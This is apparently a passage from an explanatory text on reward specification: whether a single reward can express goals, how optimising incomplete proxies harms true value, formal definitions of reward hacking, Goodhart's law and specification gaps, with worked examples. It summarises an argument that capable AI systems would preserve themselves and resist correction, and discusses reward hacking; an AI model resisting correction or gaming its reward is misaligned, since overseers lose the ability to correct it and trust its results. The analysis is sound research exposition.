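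Completeness is doubtful when values are very different in kind. Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference between an apple and a banana from having no preference at all, and cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether people can compare justice with mercy. A small improvement to one option can help tell the two cases apart, because it should settle the choice for someone who is indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and a banana will take the apple if it comes with ten pence. A judge who cannot decide between a just sentence and a merciful one will probably still be undecided if the merciful one becomes slightly cheaper to administer.

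A judge who has to choose between two sentences may pick one without thinking it better, so her choice doesn't necessarily reveal a ranking. An objective based on that choice would still treat it as a preference. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a single reward can encode only goals that are free of such incomparable values.

Independence fails in an example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children. She is indifferent between giving it to her daughter and giving it to her son, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Independence implies that the toss is exactly as good as either outcome. A defender of the axiom can reply that her son getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from her son getting it because she chose him. This restores independence and reasonably describes what she cares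 about. However, if we can always redescribe outcomes this way, no choice can ever count as a violation.

Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average also conflicts with the axioms. Suppose a delivery firm is choosing among three plans and wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while averaging at most one accident a year.

| Plan | Parcels a day | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
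| Steady | 80 | 1 |
| Fast | 100 | 1.5 |
| Slow | 50 | 0 |

The firm prefers the steady plan to the fast one, which exceeds the limit. If a coin toss decides between the slow plan and one of the other two, steady-or-slow averages 65 parcels and 0.5 accidents, while fast-or-slow averages 75 parcels and 0.75 accidents. Both gambles are within the limit, so the firm now prefers the one that includes the fast plan. This reversal violates independence. The firm's preferences also violate continuity, because the slow plan ranks between the other two, but no gamble between steady and fast is exactly as good as the slow plan. Any chance of the fast plan puts such a gamble over the limit.

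Psychologists have documented many ways people's choices violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person can have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. This is a fair answer for someone who miscalculates a probability, but the judge and the delivery firm have made no mistake in pursuing their goals.

### What weighted sums miss

The most common way to combine several aims into one number is to score each, multiply the scores by weights and add the results. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose two of these aims conflict, and three driving styles score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on them. Many people would choose the balanced style, but no weighted sum ranks it first unless a weight is negative or both are zero.

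If the weights are *v* and *w*, the larger is at least half their total, so the style that excels on the aim with the larger weight scores at least 0.5(*v* + *w*). The balanced style scores only 0.45(*v* + *w*). Adjusting the weights can therefore move the choice from one extreme to the other, but never to the balanced style.

| Scores on the two aims | Equal weights | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Lower of the two scores | Product |
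|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | **0.50** | **0.70** | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | **0.50** | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.45** | **0.20** |

The last two columns show that a single number can favour the balanced style if it combines the scores non-linearly. Someone still has to choose the formula. Using the lower score ignores any improvement in the higher one, while the product counts improvements in both.

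The choice also depends on whether the aims have to be met at the same time. A taxi that alternates daily between the two extreme styles averages 0.5 on each aim, more than the balanced style's 0.45. That may suit a company that looks only at monthly averages, but not a passenger who needs a balanced ride today.

Another remedy is to add a constraint. If the taxi maximises its score on one aim and must score at least 0.4 on the other, it chooses the balanced style. But like the iron requirement in the diet problem, the limit rules out options that only just miss it. A designer can also keep the objectives separate, discard only the options that another option matches or beats on every aim, and let a person choose from the rest. In the example, this discards none of the three styles.

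Language-model developers face the same choice when they train models on rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for a good answer. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues against merging the criteria into one weighted reward, partly because averaging tends to hide differences between answers. For example, answers that score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two criteria have the same equally weighted average, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Its method alternates between groups of criteria instead. *Focal Reward* (2026) keeps a single number but tries to combine the criteria in a better way.

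### Can a reward express every goal?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that a reward can express "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". On this view, known as the reward hypothesis, having a goal amounts to maximising expected total reward. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether this is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

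In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested the hypothesis for Markov rewards, the usual kind, which depend only on the agent's current situation and action. They found tasks that no such reward can express, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid when the agent knows only its position.

Another of their examples is easier to check. A robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall and presses a red or a blue button in each. Its owner wants it to follow a fixed routine with different colours in the two rooms, and doesn't mind which room gets which colour. There are four possible rewards, one each for red in the kitchen, blue in the kitchen, red in the hall and blue in the hall. Between them, the two acceptable routines collect each reward once per round. So do the two unacceptable routines, red in both rooms and blue in both. The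 two pairs therefore have the same total, so the acceptable routines cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward function for a task in a given environment, or proves that none exists. The method works only if rewards can take any numerical value. If they must come from a fixed, finite set, the problem becomes NP-hard. A task may also have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know in advance where the agent will act.

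One experiment measured how common inexpressible tasks are by generating random sets of acceptable behaviour in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. It tested 200 sets for each variation of the setup. In nearly every variation, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share of such tasks grew as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. Random tasks are not a sample of what people want, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real goal would have no suitable reward.

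Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories, meaning everything the agent observes and does. They prove that a Markov reward matches such preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth. Under the fifth, when two possible futures begin with the same step, that step can leave the difference in value between them unchanged or shrink it, but cannot reverse it. The robot's owner violates this axiom because she prefers blue in the hall after red in the kitchen, but red in the hall after blue in the kitchen.

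Even when a suitable reward function exists, it is not unique. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) asks what a reward of 7 means and argues that a ranking alone doesn't determine the reward function.

### Adding memory to the state

A simple reply to the robot example is to let the robot remember which button it pressed in the kitchen. "In the hall after red" and "in the hall after blue" then become separate situations, and the robot's owner can give a reward of 1 for pressing blue after red and for pressing red after blue.

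Bowling and colleagues show that if a goal satisfies the original four axioms, we can define the reward for each step as the change it makes to the utility of the whole history. These changes add up to the utility of the final history, so an agent that maximises total reward also maximises that utility. But calculating the reward may require remembering everything that has happened.

Remembering the whole sequence of past choices makes learning harder. Twenty choices between two buttons already produce more than a million possible sequences. If the agent treats each sequence as a separate situation, it rarely meets the same one twice and has little chance to learn from experience. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason to study rewards that depend only on the present.

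A richer memory also doesn't help when a goal violates any of the first four axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that an animal with several drives, such as hunger and thirst, could still be maximising one reward, because its state can include how much each drive currently matters. But independence fails when drives act as minimum requirements, as it did for the delivery firm.

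Several rewards together can express goals that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any collection of acceptable fixed routines can be characterised by some set of separate Markov rewards. For the robot, one reward could count red presses and another blue presses, with a requirement of at least one of each per round. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra expressive power comes from giving up at least one of the axioms.

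### A function that exists but that nobody can write down

A proof that a function exists may not help anyone write it. Suppose Maya's flat contains 30 objects, each of which can be in any of 10 places, giving 10³⁰ possible states. If her ranking of the states is complete and transitive, a matching function exists, and it can be built by scoring each state by the number of states ranked below it. At a million states per second, going through them once would take more than two million times the age of the universe.

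Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm that constructs a reward from preferences that satisfy all five axioms. It is efficient in that its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of observation-action pairs. But even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels allows about 1.3 × 10³⁰ different observations, and someone must be able to answer the algorithm's queries about them.

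Designers therefore use shorter descriptions that cover many states at once, such as "1 if I have coffee, 0 if I don't". The discussion post *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* discusses how to turn even this into a formal definition. The definition might refer to the positions of atoms in the person's body and in the coffee, but nobody knows how to write one without obvious loopholes. The post compares the task to defining a cat by the properties of pixels, which no one who builds image-recognition systems would attempt.

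The post accepts that any sufficiently coherent agent has preferences that a utility function can describe, and that goals within a formal system are easy to specify. In Go, the rules define which final positions are wins, so a programmer can give a win 1 and a loss 0. No comparable rules determine whether someone has coffee if the cup is cold, in the next room, or somebody else's.

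## What happens when an incomplete objective is optimised

Nobody can write down everything they mean by a goal such as "I have coffee", so designers usually write down part of the goal and have a machine optimise that part. This can work well for a long time and then do damage, even if neither the goal nor the objective has changed.

Suppose a school divides 100 teaching hours a month between subjects with a state exam, which get *a* hours, and all other subjects, which get *b*. The head teacher wants to maximise √a + √b. The square roots mean that an extra hour does more good where hours are scarce. But only exam results are easy to measure, so she has a scheduling program maximise *a* alone, starting from *a* = 10.

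| *a* (the proxy) | *b* | True value, √a + √b |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.65 |
| 30 | 70 | 13.84 |
| 50 | 50 | **14.14** |
| 70 | 30 | 13.84 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

The program helps until the exam subjects have 50 hours, because they had too little time to begin with. The first hour moved adds 0.15 to √a and takes 0.05 from √b, while the last adds 0.05 and takes 1. Beyond 90 hours, the school is worse off than before the program ran, although the proxy is still rising.

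A trial run might not reveal the problem. Anyone who checked the timetable at 20, 30 and 40 hours would find that both the proxy and the true value had risen each time.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described how, when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, optimising it often drives the others to extreme values. Music lessons have no weight in the program's objective, so it will cut any number of them to add one more hour of exam teaching. Optimisation has this effect only if the omitted variable competes with something in the objective. If music lessons used no hours that exam subjects could use, the program would gain nothing by cutting them.

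### When an omission becomes arbitrarily costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such an omission does unlimited damage. Their model has a person who wants a better world and a robot that changes it for her:

1. A state of the world is a list of *L* attributes. The person values all of them, and more of any attribute is always better.
2. Resources are limited. A constraint function *C* rises with every attribute, and only states with *C* ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute also has a floor.
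3. The robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.
4. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and pushes the proxy towards its highest possible value.

If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

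The floor may be tolerable, as in the school, where *b* can't go below 0 and so the true value never drops below 10. The main theorem covers cases where the floor can be much lower. For any level of value, however bad, optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push the true value below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if the possible states that the person rates at or above any given level always form a bounded region. Loosely, any change to the world, taken far enough, must become either impossible or undesirable. The result holds whatever algorithm the robot uses.

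Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to meet this condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the value gained per unit of resources spent on it. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually approaches zero. It fails if the head teacher values *a* + *b*, because every hour then adds the same value whether it goes to *a* or *b*. The total stays at 100 however hard the program optimises, so the omission does no harm.

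One example of the model is a system that recommends content. The designer wants to maximise the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100.

Suppose ad revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. A system that optimises only ad revenue and engagement takes resources from the other two. If it shifts them evenly, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the total ends at about 14.1, with ad revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and the other two at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated every possible pair of attributes as the proxy, and in each case the designer eventually ended up worse off than at the start.

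### Two remedies and their combination

One remedy is for the robot to leave every attribute outside the proxy unchanged, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in true value. But in the school example this would prevent any improvement, because all 100 hours are in use and the program could not add to *a* without taking from *b*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also concede that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

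The other remedy is for the person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. Checking alone guarantees nothing. A wasteful robot could destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in something it includes, so the only safe choice would be to switch the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot never wastes resources. Small enough changes are then certain to help if the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. The head teacher could safely have the program maximise *a* until *a* reached 50, when both groups of subjects have the same sensitivity, and then stop the program.

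Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, provided that each further unit of an attribute adds no more value than the last and takes at least as many resources. At each check, the person gives the robot a proxy containing only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest fixed. In the recommendation example, ad revenue (at 1) is among the most sensitive attributes and diversity (at 7) is among the least. Trading diversity for ad revenue brings both to 5 and the total to 18. Doing the same with engagement and well-being brings the total to 20, the maximum.

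All this requires the person to know how much each attribute currently matters, including those missing from the proxy. A head teacher who left music out because she could not measure it may still notice when pupils have too little of it, but one who never thought of music can't compare it with anything. The robot must also change the world slowly relative to how often the person checks, and must not interfere when the person changes the proxy.

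### Proxies that never reverse a preference

A proxy would need less supervision if improving it could never make things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such proxies exist. They compare how two reward functions rank policies, where a policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. If *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions, the functions are *hackable* when the set of available policies contains two, π and π′, such that

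J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two objective functions are *unhackable* if they never rank any two policies in opposite orders. One function may still rate two policies equally when the other rates one of them higher.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Ignoring differences in importance can also be safe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, counting each as 1 never reverses a preference, since any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, it is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, but the proxy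 ranks it below them.

The robot loses even this limited safety if it can act at random. Suppose all three rooms are worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. Cleaning the attic with probability one half then scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen for certain is worth 1 but scores 0, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

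The main theorem generalises this. If the available policies include all small variations on some policy (technically, if they contain an open set), two unhackable reward functions must rank all the policies identically, or one of them must rate every policy equally. Expected total reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, each multiplied by how often the agent expects to collect it (later occasions usually count for less), so it is linear in those frequencies. If we picture policies as points on a map and expected total reward as height, each reward function is a hillside with a constant slope. Unless the two hillsides face exactly the same way or one is flat, a small step in some direction goes up one and down the other.

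Excluding bad policies doesn't help, because the policies within any fixed margin of the best still include small variations. Considering only nearly deterministic policies doesn't help either, for the same reason.

The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as all the non-random policies in a finite environment. Skalse and colleagues show that every reward function then has an unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor trivial. Their proof gradually changes the reward function until two policies that were ranked differently tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition: the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. If they do, any other reward function must keep the original order, reverse it, or rate every policy equally, so it cannot create a tie between two policies without making them all tie. For infinite sets without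 an open subset, an unhackable partner may or may not exist.

The finite case is less reassuring than it sounds because the proof starts from the true reward, and a designer who could write down the true reward would not need a proxy.

An inaccurate model of how the world responds can mislead an agent that plans with it, even when the reward is correct. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this problem in the same way, as a reversed preference between two policies, and finds it almost unavoidable on large sets of policies. The conditions that make a safe proxy possible on a finite set don't guarantee that an inaccurate model can be both useful and safe.

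But the definition of hackability is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dish-washing robot would be unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that its reward undervalues doing so. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking.

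*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of hacking that is closer to actual harm. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under some baseline policy, and counts optimisation as hacking only if the result is worse than that baseline. By this standard, running the school's program to 100 hours is hacking, but stopping at 80 hours is not, because the true value has risen from 12.65 to 13.42. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its feedback-corrected proxy is not hackable in this weaker sense. A useful guarantee is therefore possible despite the impossibility result for the strict definition.

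### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law describes the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target when the proxy is optimised. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in work on monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a broader version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

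*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a simple formal model. Each candidate has a true value *G* and a measured score *M* = *G* + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy between them. Optimising means keeping only the candidates with the highest scores, and stronger optimisation means keeping a smaller fraction. The paper studies what happens to *G* among the remaining candidates.

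Whether optimising an incomplete objective more strongly gives better results depends largely on how common very large discrepancies are between the objective and the goal. Suppose a firm tests many applicants whose ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test measures ability exactly, except that a computer fault adds 10 points to the score of one applicant in 1,000, chosen at random. Hiring the top half gives an average ability of 0.75, and hiring the top 2% raises it to 0.97. Hiring the top 0.1% lowers it to 0.5, because those are the randomly chosen applicants whose scores the fault raised.

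Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation becomes useless and *strong* when it becomes harmful. For most of their results, they assume that the discrepancy between score and goal is independent of the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in two cases. They also add the term *benign* for when the correlation between score and goal fades but optimisation still advances the goal.

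| True goal | Discrepancy | What happens to the goal as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | It rises, then stays level |
| Normal | Normal | It keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Heavy-tailed (a power law) | It rises, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Heavy-tailed | Heavy-tailed, but less so than the goal | It keeps rising |

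How selective a search can safely be can depend heavily on the tail of the discrepancy between the score and the goal. Suppose the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect match. If both the goal and the discrepancy are normally distributed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb implies that a search can select roughly the best candidate in 50 billion before the score stops being informative. If the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, keeping less than the top 14% may already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would then require a correlation of about 0.99995.

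The damage can be unlimited if the discrepancy between the score and the goal depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance for every candidate, but extreme discrepancies are more common among worse candidates. The highest scores then come mostly from very bad candidates, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

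Majka and El-Mhamdi show that a lighter tail can be worse than a heavier one. In one of their cases, the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and its largest values tend to occur where the goal is low. As selection tightens, the expected goal falls towards zero, its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter. How the discrepancy depends on the goal can therefore matter as much as how heavy its tail is.

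El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually change what its user says they want. The measure used to score the algorithm underestimates this influence. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal correlate at 0.8, but the setting that scores best on the measure scores only 986 on the goal, when 56,539 was possible. They describe the simulation as suggestive, not compelling, evidence about real systems.

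### An argument for limiting optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these results to argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. Their argument has five premises:

1. Training never produces a model that satisfies its objective exactly.
2. The objective never captures exactly what the developer wants.
3. Under strong optimisation, gaps of this kind plausibly lead to strong Goodhart effects by default.
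4. Nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation becomes harmful.
5. Highly capable systems that act on their own would tend to preserve themselves and resist correction, because doing so helps with almost any objective.

If all five are true, continued optimisation could lead to an irreversible loss of control, and developers have to stop before a point they cannot locate. They could do this by ending training early or by using a model too small to be optimised any further.

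The premise about training is true, since models learn from finite data with finite computing power, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Part of the gap exists because training stops short of the best available model, which limits how hard the system optimises the objective. Maier and colleagues themselves recommend stopping early. Errors from limited data are more worrying because they can make the learned behaviour different from what was intended, not just weaker.

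The premise about objectives is also convincing for a system meant to satisfy human preferences in general. Maier and colleagues go further and say that even one person rarely has a coherent utility function. If so, the next premise has a problem, because the formal results assume that every candidate has a definite true value *G*. People with incomplete preferences may still agree that some outcomes are disastrous, so the conclusion could still hold, but the theorems would not apply directly.

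The third premise is the weakest. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that their formal results cover only specific families of distributions, and that nobody can observe the discrepancy's tail when nobody can write down the goal. They still think a thin tail is unlikely, because the discrepancy can grow in many directions that the objective leaves open. But many directions don't by themselves make a tail heavy, since a sum of many small, independent errors with thin tails still has a thin tail. The tail can be heavy only if some of the errors are themselves prone to extremes or if the errors reinforce each other, as they may when an algorithm changes the people who use it.

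On the other hand, harm doesn't require a heavy tail. In the school example, the difference between the proxy and the true value never exceeds 90, so it has no extreme values, but maximising *a* still lowers the true value from 14.14 to 10. The loss comes from competition for the same hours. The model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore supports Maier and colleagues better than the results on tails do, at least when a system draws on resources that people need for other purposes.

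The fourth premise is plausible, but people who can't predict the turning point may still notice when they have passed it. The head teacher can't calculate that 50 hours is best, yet she might see the school getting worse at 70 and stop the program. Maier and colleagues can reply that noticing isn't enough if the damage is irreversible or the system resists being stopped. Their argument then depends heavily on the fifth premise, which the results on Goodhart's law don't address.

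In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that staying in operation or gaining resources can help a system achieve an objective without any hostility towards people. Whether it does depends on the objective, the drawbacks and the alternatives. A trained system may not resist correction even if an ideal optimiser would, because trained systems need not maximise the objective used to train them.

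### Gaps that do no harm

Sienicki and Sienicki also object to treating every gap as a danger. Whether an omission matters depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. A specification has a serious defect if any of its highest-scoring policies is unacceptable, and even then other safeguards may stop the system from choosing or carrying out that policy.

In the school example, how much the omission matters depends on the circumstances. If the law reserves 25 hours for other subjects, the program, with the same objective, has to stop at *a* = 75. The true value there is 13.66, which is below the best possible value but well above the starting point. The omission would also hardly matter if the head teacher cared very little about the other subjects. If the true value were √a + 0.1 × √b, giving every hour to exam subjects would score 10, and the best possible timetable only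 10.05.

Real optimisers also search a limited number of options. A firm with 500 applicants has about a 61% chance of seeing no computer fault, so hiring the top scorer usually works well. With 10,000 applicants, the top scorer almost certainly has the fault. The same proxy, with the same error rate, can therefore be safe under a weak search and fail under a stronger one. This makes past success with a proxy less reassuring as systems become more capable, which supports Maier and colleagues' concern but doesn't establish their conclusion.

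Skalse and colleagues cite a study in which Pan and others built imperfect rewards for nine settings. Optimising them led to reward hacking in five, so the study doesn't show that harm is inevitable.

Limiting optimisation would also have drawbacks, and the uncertainty that motivates a limit makes it hard to set. Capping exam teaching at 30 hours would leave the true value at 13.84, short of the maximum. A cap of 95 hours would be too high, because the true value would have fallen to 11.98, below where it started. Someone who measured only the proxy could not tell which cap was better.

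Some ways of limiting optimisation need less precision. Skalse and colleagues mention *quantilisers*, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options instead of taking the single best. In the hiring example, choosing at random from the top 2% gives an average ability of 0.97, though someone still has to pick the fraction. People who can observe the true outcome, even roughly, can also increase optimisation in small steps and check the results after each one. This would work for the head teacher, who can bring back the music lessons next month, but not for a system whose first serious mistake cannot be undone.

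## How intentions are lost between a goal and a trained model

The head teacher can bring back the music lessons because she notices in time that they are missing. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried about machines that act too fast for people to correct them in time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he imagined a bottle factory run by a program that maximises production. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped six months earlier, he may be bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles he cannot sell. Wiener warned that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

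He was also thinking about machines that learn. Some checkers programs of the time weighted features such as the number of pieces won or lost, and adjusted the weights using records of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat their programmers. The programmers had chosen what the programs measured, but not the resulting strategies. An intention can therefore be lost when someone writes down the objective, and again when the machine learns from it.

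### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

In 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of the AI company DeepMind named the three stages that these two gaps separate. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants. The *design specification* is what the designer builds into the system, such as a reward function. The *revealed specification* is what the system does in practice. MacSurfer's *Google's DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail* reports that the researchers also called them the wish, the design and the behaviour.

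Rudner and Toner illustrate the difference between the ideal, the design and the behaviour with a robot that has to move a mug. Ideally, the robot gets the mug to the right place within a certain time and breaks nothing. The design might be a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. If the robot delivers the mug on time but drops it from a height and cracks it, the intention was lost between the ideal and the design, because the formula doesn't penalise cracks. If the robot instead hits a lamp, even though the formula penalised getting close to it, the intention was lost between the design and the behaviour.

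*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still divides AI safety research in the same way, into specifying the desired behaviour, building a system that meets the specification, and verifying that it does. But "design" covers several decisions that can go wrong in different ways. A developer chooses a target to predict or reward, a loss to score the errors, and data to learn from. Training then produces a model, and people use it in circumstances the data may not cover.

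### Choosing a target: health costs instead of health needs

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide which patients need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used example. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

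The intention had changed twice before anyone trained a model. The hospitals wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Benefit is hard to estimate because it depends on how each patient would have fared without help, so the hospitals assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. The developers then had the algorithm predict each patient's health costs, which insurance records contain, as a proxy for those needs.

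Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, so they could compare the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

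Across the whole sample, Black patients had on average 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 compared with 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540). They went to the emergency department more often and had fewer outpatient visits. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap to unequal access to care, which leads the health system to spend less on a Black patient than on an equally sick White patient.

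This is *misspecification*, in which the stated objective ranks some outcomes differently from the intended goal. A patient with five illnesses and expected costs of $6,000 ranks below one with three illnesses and expected costs of $9,000, and predicting costs more accurately would not change that order. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) notes that the models in this case predicted costs equally well for both groups, so a developer who checked only their accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

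Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm automatically selected. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the share would have been 46.5% without the bias, but this figure did not come from a hospital changing its rule. According to a summary by NIHCM, a health-care research foundation, changing the model to also predict the number of chronic illnesses reduced the bias by 84%.

The number of chronic illnesses is also a proxy. It counts mild high blood pressure and heart failure as one illness each, and the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most remains untested. The new target is better because it is closer to what the hospital wants and depends less on who can get treatment.

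The choice of inputs can also worsen the effects of a poor target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the same case to study which risk factors such a model should use. Suppose developers add the distance from a patient's home to the nearest clinic. People who live far away may get less treatment, so the new input makes the cost predictions more accurate. It also lowers the scores of people who are just as ill but have trouble reaching a doctor.

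### Choosing a loss: when the right penalties teach less

Even with the right target, a developer has to decide how much each kind of error matters. A model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays can raise a false alarm, which inconveniences the patient, or miss the disease, which may kill them. If doctors consider a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer would commonly make the loss for missed cases 99 times as large during training. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that this practice can make the model worse, even by the doctors' own standard.

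They compared two methods. In *weighted training*, the loss for an X-ray is −*w* × log(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and *w* is 99 for pneumonia and 1 for anything else. In *ex post weighting*, training uses the ordinary loss, with every weight equal to 1, so the model learns to estimate the actual probability *q* of pneumonia. A formula then adjusts the estimate for the costs of errors:

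adjusted prediction = 99*q* / (99*q* + 1 − *q*)

An X-ray with a 1% chance of pneumonia gets an adjusted prediction of 50%, and one with a 10% chance gets 92%. Autor and colleagues prove that, for any probability, the adjusted prediction is the one that minimises the weighted loss, so in theory the two methods should give the same answers.

In practice, ex post weighting gave better predictions. The table shows each method's average over five training runs, measured on test images. In each row, one class had 99 times the weight of the others. "Utility" is the score for the final classifications under the human's weights, and higher is better.

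| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss: weighted training | Weighted loss: ex post weighting | Utility: weighted training | Utility: ex post weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | **0.749** | 0.292 | **0.309** |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | **0.347** | 0.355 | **0.363** |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | **0.383** | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | **0.211** | 0.597 | 0.597 |
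| Cats, among ten kinds of image | 0.033 | **0.024** | 0.988 | **0.989** |
| Maple trees, among a hundred kinds | 0.188 | **0.159** | 0.960 | **0.969** |

For pneumonia, the weighted loss was 7% lower when the weights were applied after training instead of during it. For every condition except infiltration, the worst run with weights applied after training beat the best run with weighted training. The effect on final classifications was smaller, and for cardiomegaly and infiltration there was none on average. Weighted training still easily beat an ordinary model with unadjusted predictions.

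Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two roles of the loss, which guides how the model chooses a prediction from what it has learned and determines how much the model gains by learning more. Heavy weights push nearly all predictions of pneumonia towards 100%, so further learning changes them very little. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 50% chance of pneumonia and could learn to separate them into two equal groups with chances of 30% and 70%. This would reduce the average ordinary loss by 12%. Under the weighted loss, the predictions would change only from 99% to 98% for one group and nearly 100% for the other, and the average loss would fall by 6%.

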